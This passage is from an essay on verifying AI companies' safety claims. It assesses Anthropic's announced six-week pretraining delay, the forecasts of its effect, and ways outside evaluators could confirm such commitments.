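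That is a big advantage over METR's work at Anthropic, where METR saw much more but had to withhold most of the best evidence. OpenAI still chose which text to measure and which models to include, though. Its code might have become easier to predict because AI now writes more of it. An embedded evaluator could check for this by running the same models on other text, and could confirm that OpenAI hadn't left out any models.

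### Anthropic's delayed training run

Eight days after OpenAI's release, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's recent actions as first steps towards rules he wants for the whole industry. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said the delay was meant to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

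The claim names an action and a rough date, so it is much easier to test than "safety first". Anthropic breaks the promise if it starts the run before January. But Amodei said only that the company would require a higher standard of security and alignment, so outsiders can't judge whether it has met that standard when the run begins. A company could also get around such a promise by training a slightly smaller model in December and classifying it as research.

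The financial cost of a six-week delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic's contracted computing bills average roughly $8 billion over that time, but the money isn't wasted because the company can use the same computers for smaller experiments or to serve customers. The delay probably hurts Anthropic more by reducing its lead. Amodei argued that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay would use up almost half of its lead.

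The news also brought benefits, pleasing safety researchers and supporting Amodei's campaign for regulation. It came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei wrote that the company had decided "recently", so it's unclear whether investors who bought shares on 18 November could have known about the decision.

By 5 December, outsiders could confirm very little beyond the announcement. They had no dated plan showing that the run would otherwise have started in November. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage as planned. Another replied that if the delay were fake, somebody inside would probably reveal it. That is some protection, since many employees must know the schedule. Anthropic is also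 a listed company now, so a deliberate lie about its next model could lead to a fraud claim.

A third reader said that besides delaying, Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety. If so, that could turn out to be the larger sacrifice, and staff could easily tell whether it had happened. The same reader believed that OpenAI had slowed down by a similar amount because of safety problems. If that were true, Anthropic would have given up less of its lead.

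Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the delay's benefit in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The group's model suggests that a six-week pause in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so the training run can use better methods when it starts and make up most of the lost time.

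The forecasters were more impressed by a less noticed promise in the essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. The forecasters estimate that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A short wait repeated for every model would therefore delay automation more than a single longer wait.

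The small figure of two or three days doesn't measure everything Anthropic hoped to achieve. Six weeks of security work could stop a thief from copying the finished model, and better alignment could prevent an accident. Outsiders would need to know what the company improved to judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

Lifland's group called the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making AI very safe would take many years of slowdown and an international agreement. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that when Anthropic races to stay ahead, it pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable.

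How strongly the announcement supports Anthropic's commitment depends on how many uncommitted companies would have accepted the same delay for the same publicity. Some probably would have, since Anthropic could keep using its computers and selling its current models. The announcement is still better evidence of commitment than another speech, because the company gave up at least some of its lead and made a specific claim that its staff could contradict.

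METR could strengthen that evidence without publishing trade secrets. It could compare the original schedule with the computing logs to confirm when the run started. It could also ask Anthropic for the security and alignment standards in writing, and report in January whether the company met them before the run began.
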